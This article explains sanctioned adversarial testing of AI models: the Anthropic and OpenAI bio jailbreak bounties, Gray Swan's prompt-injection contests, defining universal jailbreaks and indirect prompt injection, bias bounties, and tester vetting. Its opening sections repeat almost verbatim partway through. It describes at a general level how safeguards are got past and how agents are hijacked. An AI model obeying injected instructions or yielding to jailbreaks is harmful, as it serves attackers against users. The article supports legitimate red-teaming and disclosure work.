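# Sanctioned adversarial users: vetted and rewarded outsiders who look for flaws in AI products

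## What a sanctioned adversarial user is and where the role came from

A sanctioned adversarial user, or outside tester, is someone outside an AI company who attacks its AI system with permission and reports the weaknesses, usually in the hope of payment. The role comes from computer security, where software firms have long paid outsiders to report security flaws in their products. Since the early 2020s, AI developers have been adapting the role to test how their models behave.

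Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs a biology bounty for testers it has accepted. Under the terms in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), each tester signs a nondisclosure agreement and receives free access to a model with the same protections as Anthropic's latest one, along with a confidential set of harmful biology questions that the model should refuse. The tester tries to find one technique that gets detailed answers across the set. Anthropic scores those answers for detail and accuracy and pays up to $35,000 for each new technique. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs a similar programme. In its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), testers had to find a single prompt that would get five biology questions answered in a fresh conversation without triggering the company's moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) turned that contest into an ongoing programme and doubled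 the top reward to $50,000.

### The role and its neighbours

An AI developer permits sanctioned adversarial users to make attacks that it would otherwise treat as misuse. The testers agree to report what they find, and someone rewards the useful reports. The reward is normally money, but it can include other benefits. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that runs contests in attacking AI models, also issues training certificates and invites its top performers onto real testing engagements. Testers need not belong to a particular profession. The most successful contestant on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

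Other people do similar work outside this arrangement. An employee on a company's red team (the term comes from military and security exercises in which one group plays the attacker) has permission and must report, but earns a salary regardless of what they find. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) distinguished red teams, which use a company's own people to test its systems, from bounties, which give unaffiliated individuals a formal way to raise concerns. Usage has blurred since then, and Anthropic also describes the work of its bounty participants as red-teaming, so the term alone no longer shows whether the attacker was an employee.

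Evaluation organisations are closer to the role. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the terms on which the biosecurity group examined OpenAI's model before its release in November 2026. SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered a final report on 13 November. The variants OpenAI supplied included one with no biological safeguards, whereas Anthropic's bounty tester faces the protected model. SecureBio was also assigned to measure what the model could do and how well its protections held, so it would have had something to report even if it had broken nothing, while a bounty tester in that position normally has nothing to submit.

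Contractors and bounty hunters also tend to be paid differently. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reproduces a scheme by the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that studies harms from algorithms, in which contractors receive their fee regardless of findings, while a bounty pays for a finding and generally pays nothing for repeats.

An ordinary user may run into a flaw by accident and may even report it. An unsanctioned jailbreaker attacks on purpose, often with the same techniques as a sanctioned outside tester, but has no obligation to report what they find. In *FLARE-AI*, a study of how people report AI flaws, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that many jailbreaks end up on social media, "sometimes irresponsibly". They put part of the blame on reporting channels that even experienced researchers struggle to find. Some jailbreakers therefore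 remain unsanctioned because they don't know where to report flaws.

### The basic terms

A flaw here means any behaviour of an AI system that breaks its developer's policy or could cause harm. Longpre and colleagues define the word about as broadly. They reserve "incident" for an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, and "vulnerability" for the conditions, chiefly in software security, that may lead to an incident. The broad definition of a flaw is useful because it covers a chatbot giving a stranger detailed help with a biological weapon, even if the code runs as the programmers wrote it.

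Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Some are part of the model, which its developer has trained to refuse. Others are separate, such as a safety classifier, a usually smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. SecureBio's tests show how one safeguard can hide a weakness in another. With the classifiers switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused SecureBio's benchmark requests for help with evading screening. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused them, so a tester who saw only the finished product would have been unlikely to notice the weakness. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request.

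A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which depend on the details of a particular question or context, from universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of prompts. Its bounty is for universal jailbreaks, presumably because a person with a dangerous project has many questions, and a universal jailbreak spares them from having to find a new one for each.

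In practice, a "universal" jailbreak is one that works on a fixed list of questions. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024) defined a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) used ten questions, and the GPT-5.5 programme used five. A technique that works on five biology questions would count as universal even if it failed on a sixth, or on anything outside biology.

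Indirect prompt injection targets AI agents, which browse, read and act on a user's behalf. An attacker hides instructions in material the agent will come across during a task, such as a web page or forum post, hoping the agent will obey them. This calls for rather different defences from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker rather than the victim.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws they report under set rules. Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker about a flaw first, allowing a limited time for a fix, and then publishing it. Both practices grew out of an antagonistic relationship between software vendors and outside researchers, according to Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*. They let researchers work openly and earn money from their findings, and they gave vendors time to act on those findings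 before the public learned of them. Brundage and colleagues note in the 2020 report that a bounty has to compete with other options, since a person who discovers a flaw can also expose it publicly or sell it to somebody else.

### Where the software model fits badly

The 2020 report acknowledged that software vulnerabilities and the limitations of AI systems are not perfectly analogous. Experience since then has made it easier to see where the analogy is weak.

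Chance makes flaws in language models harder to reproduce than conventional software bugs. A software security report relies on a proof of concept, a demonstration that triggers the bug. OpenAI runs a conventional security bounty alongside its AI ones, with payouts of up to $172,000. It values a reliable proof of concept because that isolates the bug and shows when an attacker can exploit it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Under the rules of the public bounty for safety flaws that OpenAI (2026) opened in March, text that hijacks a user's agent qualifies only if the hijacking is reproducible at least 50% of the time.

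A threshold of this sort makes reports easier to check, but attacks that fall below it can still be dangerous. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1, far below OpenAI's threshold, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is about 88%. An attacker who plants text on a busy website may get far more than twenty attempts.

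Repair is also harder to define for an AI system than for ordinary software. A programmer can often replace a faulty line of code and ship a new version. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked what "patching" would mean for an AI system, and how to weigh a defence against the resources it requires and any loss of accuracy. Retraining a model or tightening a classifier can change how it handles many requests at once, and some of the requests it newly blocks will be harmless (false positives).

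According to the 2020 report, a developer might sometimes pay for a flaw with no ready fix, because accurate documentation itself helps users and developers often don't claim that their systems are fully robust. In its public bounty, however, OpenAI considers rewarding flaws outside its listed categories only if the finding shows a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A carefully documented general weakness that nobody yet knows how to remove may well earn nothing under those terms.

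It can also be unclear whose flaw it is, since one technique may work on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues call such flaws universal. (Anthropic uses the word differently, for a jailbreak that works across many questions but perhaps on only one model.) Software has the same problem when many products share a component. But in the comparison of 12 reporting channels by Longpre and colleagues, the four that belong to AI developers each accept reports only about that developer's own systems. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to notify every affected company separately, using forms that require different information.

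The last difficulty is that harm is a matter of degree. Security bounties also grade severity, but mostly by the access or data an attacker gains. The harm in a model's answer depends on how much it adds to what the person asking could have found without it. OpenAI's public bounty therefore excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine, and Anthropic pays on a sliding scale. Someone has to read and judge each answer, and judging answers about biology requires knowledge of the subject.

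These differences are not absolute, since many software bugs are intermittent and some have no clean fix. But an AI flaw can be intermittent, unfixable, shared and arguable all at once, and bounty rules written for software don't readily cover that combination.

### From a question to standing programmes

The idea entered the discussion of AI risk through *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford. In an appendix, the paper noted that some software vendors pay for vulnerabilities and asked whether to expect, or encourage, AI vendors to do the same. It also asked whether governments, charities or philanthropists might pay where vendors would not, for example for flaws in popular open-source tools. It raised the more sceptical possibility that everyone should presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure, which would leave little point in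 disclosing each new weakness privately.

Two years later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by an overlapping group of 59 authors, turned the question into a recommendation that AI developers pilot "bias and safety bounties". It said that outsiders had too little incentive, and no formal process, to look for such problems, and that journalists and civil society groups had ended up doing much of the work. The paper was about how developers could support their claims with evidence. It argued that wider scrutiny, as well as helping to get problems fixed, would make it more likely that someone would confirm or refute a claim that a system was safe. It also listed questions a pilot would have to settle, which still cover most arguments about outside testers: how to scale payment to severity, how to evaluate submissions, when to disclose, how to build the reporting interface, how to handle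 fixes and how to avoid perverse incentives.

The 59 authors also warned that the community of bounty hunters might be too small to give strong assurance. Some evidence supports this concern. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to attack frontier models has shrunk as the targets have changed from chatbots to agents, which take more technical skill to test. His company sells access to such people, so he is well placed to know but not neutral.

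Sanctioned adversarial users of AI products first looked for bias. In 2020, Twitter users complained that the tool that cropped pictures for previews was racially biased. Twitter analysed the tool, partly withdrew it, and in July 2021 offered prizes to anyone who could document further harms. It gave contestants the cropping model, its code and one week to work. Judges scored each entry by the type of harm, then applied multipliers for factors such as severity and the number of people affected. The five prizes totalled $7,000.

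The survey by Kucenko and colleagues collects criticisms of the contest. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, called the cropping tool a relatively unimportant algorithm and pointed out that the algorithms that order the timeline and target advertisements stayed closed. The Algorithmic Justice League objected that awarding points for the number of people affected steers contestants away from harms to small groups, such as trans people, and that the users who first raised the alarm got neither money nor recognition. The objection about scoring seems to me to apply also to contests that look for flaws other than bias.

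## What a sanctioned adversarial user is and where the role came from

A sanctioned adversarial user, or outside tester, is a person outside an AI company who attacks its AI system with permission and reports the weaknesses, usually in the hope of payment. The role comes from computer security, where software companies have long paid outsiders for reports of security flaws in their products. AI developers have been adapting the role to test their models' behaviour since the early 2020s.

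Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs a biology bounty for testers it has accepted. Under the terms in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), each tester signs a nondisclosure agreement and receives free access to a model with the same protections as Anthropic's latest one, along with a confidential set of harmful biology questions that the model should refuse. The tester tries to find one technique that draws out detailed answers across the set. Anthropic scores the answers for detail and accuracy and pays up to $35,000 for each new technique. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs a similar bounty. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked testers for a single prompt that would draw answers to five biology questions in a fresh conversation without triggering the company's moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned that contest into an ongoing programme and doubled the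 top reward to $50,000.

### The role and its neighbours

The developer permits sanctioned adversarial users to attack its product in ways it would otherwise treat as misuse. The testers agree to report what they find, and somebody rewards the useful reports, normally with money. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that runs contests in attacking AI models, also issues training certificates and invites top performers onto real testing engagements. Testers can come from any profession. The most successful contestant on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

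Several other kinds of people do similar work on different terms. Employees on a company's red team (the term comes from military and security exercises in which one group plays the attacker) have permission and must report what they find, but they earn a salary whether or not they find flaws. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes red teams, which use a company's own staff to test its systems, from bounties, which give people outside it a formal way to raise concerns. The term has since been used more loosely. Anthropic also calls its bounty participants' work red-teaming, so the word no longer shows whether the attacker was an employee.

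Evaluation organisations come closer to the role. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, and *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes the terms. SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered a final report on 13 November. The variants OpenAI supplied included one with no biological safeguards, whereas Anthropic's bounty testers face the protected model. SecureBio was also assigned to measure what the model could do and how well its protections held, so it would have had something to report even if it had broken nothing, while a bounty tester in that position normally has nothing to submit.

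Pay tends to follow the same division. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reproduces a scheme by the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that studies harms from algorithms, in which contractors are paid regardless of what they find, while a bounty pays for a finding and generally pays nothing for duplicates.

An ordinary user may find a flaw by accident and even report it. An unsanctioned jailbreaker attacks on purpose, often with the same techniques as an outside tester, but has no obligation to report anything. In *FLARE-AI*, a study of how people report AI flaws, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that many jailbreaks end up on social media, "sometimes irresponsibly". They partly blame reporting channels that even experienced researchers struggle to find. Some unsanctioned jailbreakers might therefore have been outside testers if they had known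 where to apply.

### The basic terms

A flaw here means any behaviour of an AI system that breaks its developer's policy or could cause harm. Longpre and colleagues define the word about as broadly. They reserve "incident" for an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, and "vulnerability" for the conditions, chiefly in software security, that may lead to an incident. The broad definition of a flaw is useful because it includes a chatbot that gives a stranger detailed help with a biological weapon, even if its code runs exactly as the programmers wrote it.

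Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train the model itself to refuse, and they can add outside protections such as a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. SecureBio's tests show how one safeguard can make up for a weakness in another. With the classifiers switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused the requests in SecureBio's benchmark on evading screening, but every variant with the full production safeguards refused them. A tester who saw only the finished product would therefore have had little chance of noticing the weakness. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the benchmark.

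A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which depend on the details of a particular question or context, from universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of prompts. It offers its bounty for universal jailbreaks, presumably because a person with a dangerous project has many questions and, with a universal jailbreak, would not have to find a new one for each.

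Anthropic's August 2024 announcement, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, defined a jailbreak as "universal" if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) used ten questions, and the GPT-5.5 programme used five. A technique that works on five biology questions can therefore count as universal even if it would fail on a sixth, or on anything outside biology.

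Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which browse, read and act on a user's behalf. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will come across during a task, such as a web page or forum post, hoping the agent will obey them. The user is the victim of this attack, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws they report under set rules. Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker about a flaw first, allowing a limited time for a fix, and then publishing. Both practices grew out of hostility between software vendors and outside researchers, as Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) recall in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*. The new practices let researchers earn money from their findings and let vendors learn of flaws before the public did. Brundage and colleagues, in the 2020 report, point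 out that a bounty has to compete with other options, since a person who finds a flaw can also expose it publicly or sell it to somebody else.

### Where the software model fits badly

The 2020 report noted that the analogy between software vulnerabilities and the limitations of AI systems is imperfect. Experience since then has made it easier to see where the analogy fails.

One difference between testing language models and testing conventional software is the role of chance. A software security report relies on a proof of concept, a demonstration that triggers the bug. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), OpenAI runs a conventional security bounty beside its AI ones, with payouts of up to $172,000, and values a reliable proof of concept because it isolates the bug and shows when an attacker can exploit it. Language models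 normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety flaws in March. Under its rules, text that hijacks a user's agent qualifies only if testers can reproduce the hijacking at least 50% of the time.

Such a threshold makes reports easier to check, but attacks that fall below it can still be dangerous. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1, far below OpenAI's threshold, that chance is about 88% after twenty attempts. An attacker who plants text on a busy website may get far more than twenty attempts.

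Repair is also harder to define for an AI system than for ordinary software. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can often replace it and ship a new version. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked what the equivalent of "patching" would be for an AI system, and how to weigh a defence against the resources it requires and any loss of accuracy. Retraining a model or tightening a classifier can change the system's behaviour on many requests, and some of the requests it newly blocks may be false positives, meaning harmless requests blocked by mistake.

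The 2020 report suggests that a developer might sometimes pay for a flaw with no ready fix, because accurate documentation itself helps users and often nobody claims that an AI system is fully robust. OpenAI's public bounty is more restrictive. For flaws outside its listed categories, OpenAI considers a reward only if the finding shows a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A general weakness that nobody yet knows how to remove may well earn nothing, however carefully the tester has documented it.

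It can also be unclear whose flaw it is, since one technique may work on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues call such flaws universal, while Anthropic uses "universal" for a jailbreak that works across many questions, possibly on only one model. Software has the same problem when many products share a component. But of the 12 reporting channels that Longpre and colleagues compared, four belong to AI developers, and each of those accepts reports only about that developer's own systems. Recipients don't pass reports on by default, so the finder has to notify every affected company separately, using forms that require different information.

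AI bounties also have to judge severity differently from security bounties, which mostly grade the access or data an attacker gains. The harm in a model's answer depends on how much it adds to what the person asking could have found anyway. OpenAI therefore excludes from its public bounty any jailbreak that produces only rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine, and Anthropic pays on a sliding scale. Someone has to read the answer and judge its harm, which for biology requires knowledge of the subject.

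These differences are not absolute, since many software bugs are intermittent and some have no clean fix. But an AI flaw can be intermittent, hard to fix, found in several companies' products and open to argument all at once.

### From a question to standing programmes

The idea entered the discussion of AI risk as a question. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford, asks in an appendix whether one should expect, or encourage, AI vendors to pay for vulnerabilities, as some software vendors do. It also asks whether governments or philanthropists might pay where vendors would not, for example for flaws in popular open-source tools. It then raises the more sceptical possibility that everyone should presume AI systems vulnerable until they are proven secure, in which case disclosing each new weakness privately would have little point.

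Two years later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by an overlapping group of 59 authors, turned the question into a recommendation that AI developers pilot "bias and safety bounties". They argued that outsiders had too little incentive, and no formal process, to look for such problems, and that investigative journalists and civil society groups had been doing much of the work. They were interested in how developers could back their claims with evidence, as well as in fixing problems, and they expected wider scrutiny to make it more likely that someone would confirm or refute a claim that a system was safe. They wrote that a pilot would have to settle when to disclose problems and how to scale payment to severity, evaluate submissions, build the reporting interface, handle fixes and avoid perverse incentives.

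The 59 authors also warned that the community of bounty hunters might be too small to give strong assurance. There is some sign that they were right. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to attack frontier models now that the targets have changed from chatbots to agents, which take more technical skill to test. The community around his platform has held at about 15,000, but he said this was only because the company worked to keep it engaged. Fredrikson's business depends on such people, so he is well placed to know but not neutral.

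Rewards for finding flaws in AI began with bias. In 2020, Twitter users complained of racial bias in the tool that cropped pictures for previews. Twitter analysed the tool, partly withdrew it, and in July 2021 offered prizes to anyone who could document further harms. It gave contestants the cropping model and its code, and they had one week to enter. Judges scored each entry by the type of harm, then applied multipliers for factors such as its severity and the number of people affected. The five prizes totalled $7,000.

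Kucenko and colleagues collect the criticisms that followed. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch called the cropping tool a relatively unimportant algorithm and noted that the ones that drive the timeline and target advertisements stayed closed. The Algorithmic Justice League objected that extra points for harms with many victims steer contestants away from harms to small groups, such as trans people. It also objected that the users who first pointed out the problem received neither money nor recognition. The scoring objection applies beyond bias, since any scale that rewards the number of people affected gives testers a reason to ignore rare but serious harms.

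In November 2024, Kucenko and colleagues searched English-language sources and found only four later programmes. Some of these fit the role loosely. In 2022 Bias Buccaneers, a nonprofit founded by the organisers of Twitter's contest, asked entrants to build a model that labels synthetic faces. Humane Intelligence, another nonprofit, held a contest to choose sites for planting trees in India. A 2024 contest held by the US Department of Defense fit the role better. Members of the American public questioned a language model in a chat window, and the winner, Keith Hoodlet, showed among other things that it discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that superior officers were men. Because the model was open-source, the contest was close to the 2018 idea of a government paying people to find flaws. By then, no company except Twitter had held a bias bounty on its own AI tool. Kayser-Bril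 argues that this is because security flaws cost companies money and attract regulators, while the people harmed by a biased algorithm are not its paying customers.

Bounties for safety flaws came later than bounties for software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's bug bounty, opened in 2023, paid for software vulnerabilities but not for jailbreaks. In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) stated that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. By Anthropic's account, this was slightly overstated, because the company had already been rewarding reports of model safety issues through an invitation-only programme. That month, Anthropic announced a bounty of up to $15,000, also by invitation, for universal jailbreaks against a safeguard system it had not yet released.

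After that, the contests became more common and then permanent. In May 2025 Anthropic closed one invitation-only bounty and moved its participants into another, focused on its new model Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). OpenAI's ten-question contest followed in July 2025. By the summer of 2026 both companies accepted applications to their biology bounties on a rolling basis.

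OpenAI's public safety bounty of March 2026 has changed little for jailbreaks, which it leaves to private campaigns. It covers hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information and abuse of accounts. The table shows the main forms of the role as of late 2026. Outsiders can use the unpaid channel to report flaws that no bounty covers, but it lacks the reward that is part of the role.

| Form | Example | Who may enter |
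|---|---|---|
| Invited bounty | OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program, for universal jailbreaks on biology | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts |
| Open safety bounty | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, for hijacked agents and other abuse | Any interested researcher, through the public programme |
| Unpaid reporting channel | Anthropic's email address for safety reports | Anyone |
| Public arena (an online contest with prizes) | Gray Swan's Arena, with $300,000 for indirect prompt injections in autumn 2026 (Kahn) | The public, beginners included |
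| Private arena | Gray Swan's closed contests for AI developers, sometimes on models without safeguards (Kahn) | Vetted participants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |

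## How testers are selected and accredited

OpenAI and Anthropic select testers for their biology bounties mainly by application. Gray Swan lets anyone attack models on its public Arena and then recruits from those who do well. Researchers have also proposed that a body independent of the developers vet testers. In all three approaches, a check that keeps out people who would misuse their access will also turn away some who would have found flaws.

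### Applying to a developer

For its GPT-5.5 contest in the spring of 2026, OpenAI invited people from what it called a "vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and reviewed new applications. The ongoing programme that followed takes applications on a rolling basis. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must already have a ChatGPT account. Those accepted sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) and join the platform where OpenAI runs the bounty.

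OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) gave applicants three weeks to submit a brief track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI has since dropped the plan, which makes applying quicker but removes the one place where somebody without a well-known employer or past findings could show promise. In other respects the process has become more lenient. Applicants who missed the first group of GPT-5.5 testers stayed in consideration for later groups, and nobody who had applied to the GPT-5.5 contest had to reapply when it became an ongoing programme.

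Anthropic runs its bounty through HackerOne, a company that hosts bug bounties for many organisations. Applicants create a HackerOne account and fill in Anthropic's form. Anthropic sends accepted applicants an invitation through HackerOne. They then sign an NDA and open an account on Anthropic's developer platform, using an email alias from HackerOne. Anthropic gives them the question set and free model access, which they may use only for authorised attacks. The alias presumably helps Anthropic tell its testers from real attackers, whose prompts may look much the same. It may also help Anthropic check whether its monitoring notices the attacks, which is another aim of the programme.

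Neither company mentions checking identity documents on its programme page or explains how much experience applicants need, though either may check more than it publishes. An affiliation and a platform account are fairly weak evidence of a person's identity and even weaker evidence of their intentions.

The NDA also affects who takes part, because some people won't sign it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes a forum user who was interested in the GPT-5.5 bounty but thought that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". One comment doesn't show how many capable testers agree. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, so both know the reporting process from the tester's side.

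They also argue that researchers rejected from the bounty programs have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that produces dangerous biological information. That is slightly too strong in Anthropic's case, since anyone can email it a safety report. But a rejected applicant who does so doesn't get the question set, free model access or a reward.

### Earning a place through contests

The contestants who are best at breaking models on Gray Swan's public Arena can move on to the company's private work. Newcomers can practise on beginners' challenges between the major competitions. All the Arena's models have their safeguards on, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn. The private work sometimes involves models without safeguards. *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan's sales page, describes the private testers as top Arena performers whom the company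 has "hand-selected". Success in the Arena can't replace vetting, because a skilled tester may still have bad intentions.

The contests do provide some evidence about testers' conduct. The Arena's rules require a human participant to drive each AI agent under test. If a participant ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't, Gray Swan bars them from that competition and future ones. A year of competing without trouble is therefore evidence about a tester's conduct that an application form can't provide.

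The route into paid testing has become more formal. When Gray Swan (2025) introduced weekly challenges in June of that year, it stressed that they weren't "a course or a certification", but by October 2026 it was also issuing training certificates. In the weekly challenges, each successful attack added to a contestant's profile, which the company presented as a way to attract employers. It said that it had hired more than ten contractors directly from the Arena, along with several full-time staff and some interns. The company's own figures suggest that the Arena leads to paid work for only a small share of entrants.

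Fredrikson's account of who does well has changed as the models have. He said the Melbourne lawyer who topped the original Arena just happened to be good at tricking models. When that contest opened in September 2024, most targets were chatbots that followed their developers' policies badly, and clever contestants could usually break even the best-protected ones within about a day. Today, contestants who attack agents have to set up a realistic test environment and plant the attack where the agent will find it. Fredrikson says the pool of testers is shrinking because this takes more expertise.

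He doesn't think newcomers are shut out. He told Kahn that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could "probably" become "pretty competent" without years of experience. The two claims are compatible if people can learn the skills but fewer arrive with them, which would explain why Gray Swan now trains contestants as well as ranking them. The company also needs a steady supply of recruits, so it has a reason to be encouraging.

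*Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a profile of Gray Swan in Forbes' Bosnian edition, describes another contestant, Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment. He began for fun, entered more than 1,000 Arena challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, which Forbes notes isn't much for a well-paid software engineer. Because he already worked in security, he fits Fredrikson's description of the newer kind of tester better than the lawyer does.

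The size of the Arena community shows little about how many such people there are. Kahn's figure of about 15,000 in October 2026 was the membership of a chat channel. Six weeks later Gray Swan (2026) claimed more than 23,000 red-teamers without explaining how it had counted them, so the two numbers may measure different things. Many people who sign up for such contests achieve little. The security training company Hack The Box ran a ten-day AI red-teaming contest with HackerOne, and only 43% of registrants completed at least one challenge, although some of the others may never have tried.

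### What existing credentials cover

Several companies now sell certifications in attacking AI systems. *Introducing OSAI* (2026), from the security training company OffSec, describes a course and certification with a 24-hour red-team challenge, designed for security professionals who have to deal with risks in AI systems, data pipelines and the software that connects them. Hack The Box planned an AI Red Teamer certification for early 2026. Learn Prompting, another training company, tells candidates on its exam's sales page, *AI Red Teaming*, that its badge will let recruiters know they're in "the top 1%" of experts. Passing the exam can't show this unless someone has also measured the skills of the other experts.

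A developer can use these certificates to identify applicants who know how to attack a system, but not to predict what they would do with a dangerous answer. The certified skills may also not suit the task. Security training is useful for hijacking agents, but a biology bounty also benefits from testers who can tell whether a model's answer is accurate.

Other credentials are less relevant than they sound. CREST, an industry body for cybersecurity firms, has accredited ten companies under a standard it added in July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. The standard covers the responsible use of AI in penetration testing, which means attacking a client's computer systems with permission. It applies to firms that use AI as a tool, so an individual who attacks AI models can't obtain the accreditation, and it wouldn't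 show that they were good at it.

A California law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires a state agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. Both individuals and firms can register. A registered firm must make sure that the people it assigns to an audit have the necessary skills between them.

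But the register is for people who carry out covered audits, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Somebody who tries to jailbreak a model for a bounty wouldn't normally have to register. Registration also wouldn't prove much about a tester's ability, because auditors submit business details, any certifications they hold, a description of their services and their standard procedures, but don't take an exam. The agency also has to display a notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

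Parts of the law might still suit a register of testers. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving notice and a chance to contest the decision. The law's independence rules are also stricter than any in the bounties, since an individual auditor may not seek a job with the audited company during the audit. Gray Swan advertised its weekly challenges in 2025 partly by saying that sponsors and research labs were watching the results. Testers who hope a developer will hire them have a reason to impress it, but they may also be reluctant to embarrass it.

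### Vetting by a third party

None of the credentials above combines a check on a tester's identity and intentions with a test of skill. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that developers let trusted independent organisations review researchers before they get access. These could include universities or the National AI Research Resource (a US programme that gives researchers access to computing power). The paper argues that such organisations would be free of "misaligned corporate incentives". They would also add capacity, since each could review its own applicants, and the paper expects them to help in exchange for wider participation in red-teaming.

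Universities are a natural choice for vetting their own researchers because they already know their staff and students and have something to lose if one of them misbehaves. Somebody like the Melbourne lawyer has no such institution to vouch for them. Unless the reviewing bodies accepted outsiders, a system based on universities would replace one narrow group of testers with another.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a single clearinghouse that would collect jailbreak reports, grade findings and coordinate fixes. Anyone who wanted to submit a report would accept a limited NDA and go through "know-your-customer" accreditation, a banking term for checking who a client is before doing business with them. The proposal would help people whom bounty programs have rejected, if the clearinghouse accepted them.

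In the 2024 proposal, a third party reviews researchers before they start testing, whereas the clearinghouse would check them when they want to report something. By then they may already have found the jailbreak. An identity check at that stage can deter fraud and help with payment, but it can't stop a malicious person from attacking the model, and it might even discourage reports from people who want to stay anonymous. Clearinghouse accreditation would widen access more if developers also agreed to accept it for entry to their own programmes, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't ask them to.

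### Who should choose the attackers

A developer that picks its own testers can exclude its critics. It can also unintentionally pick people with similar backgrounds, who then try similar attacks. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), by the researchers who made the 2024 proposal, argues more broadly for independence. It says outside research is essential so that AI companies "do not grade their own homework", and that few companies let outside experts test their systems, for fear of exposing flaws. It also argues that protecting more researchers would make evaluations more numerous and more diverse.

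Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise the bounties at length, but they don't allege that OpenAI or Anthropic has rejected anybody for being a critic. It would be hard to tell if either had, because Anthropic forbids its testers to reveal who else is taking part, and neither company gives the number of applications and acceptances on its programme page. Each could publish those numbers, with broad reasons for rejection, without revealing any attack.

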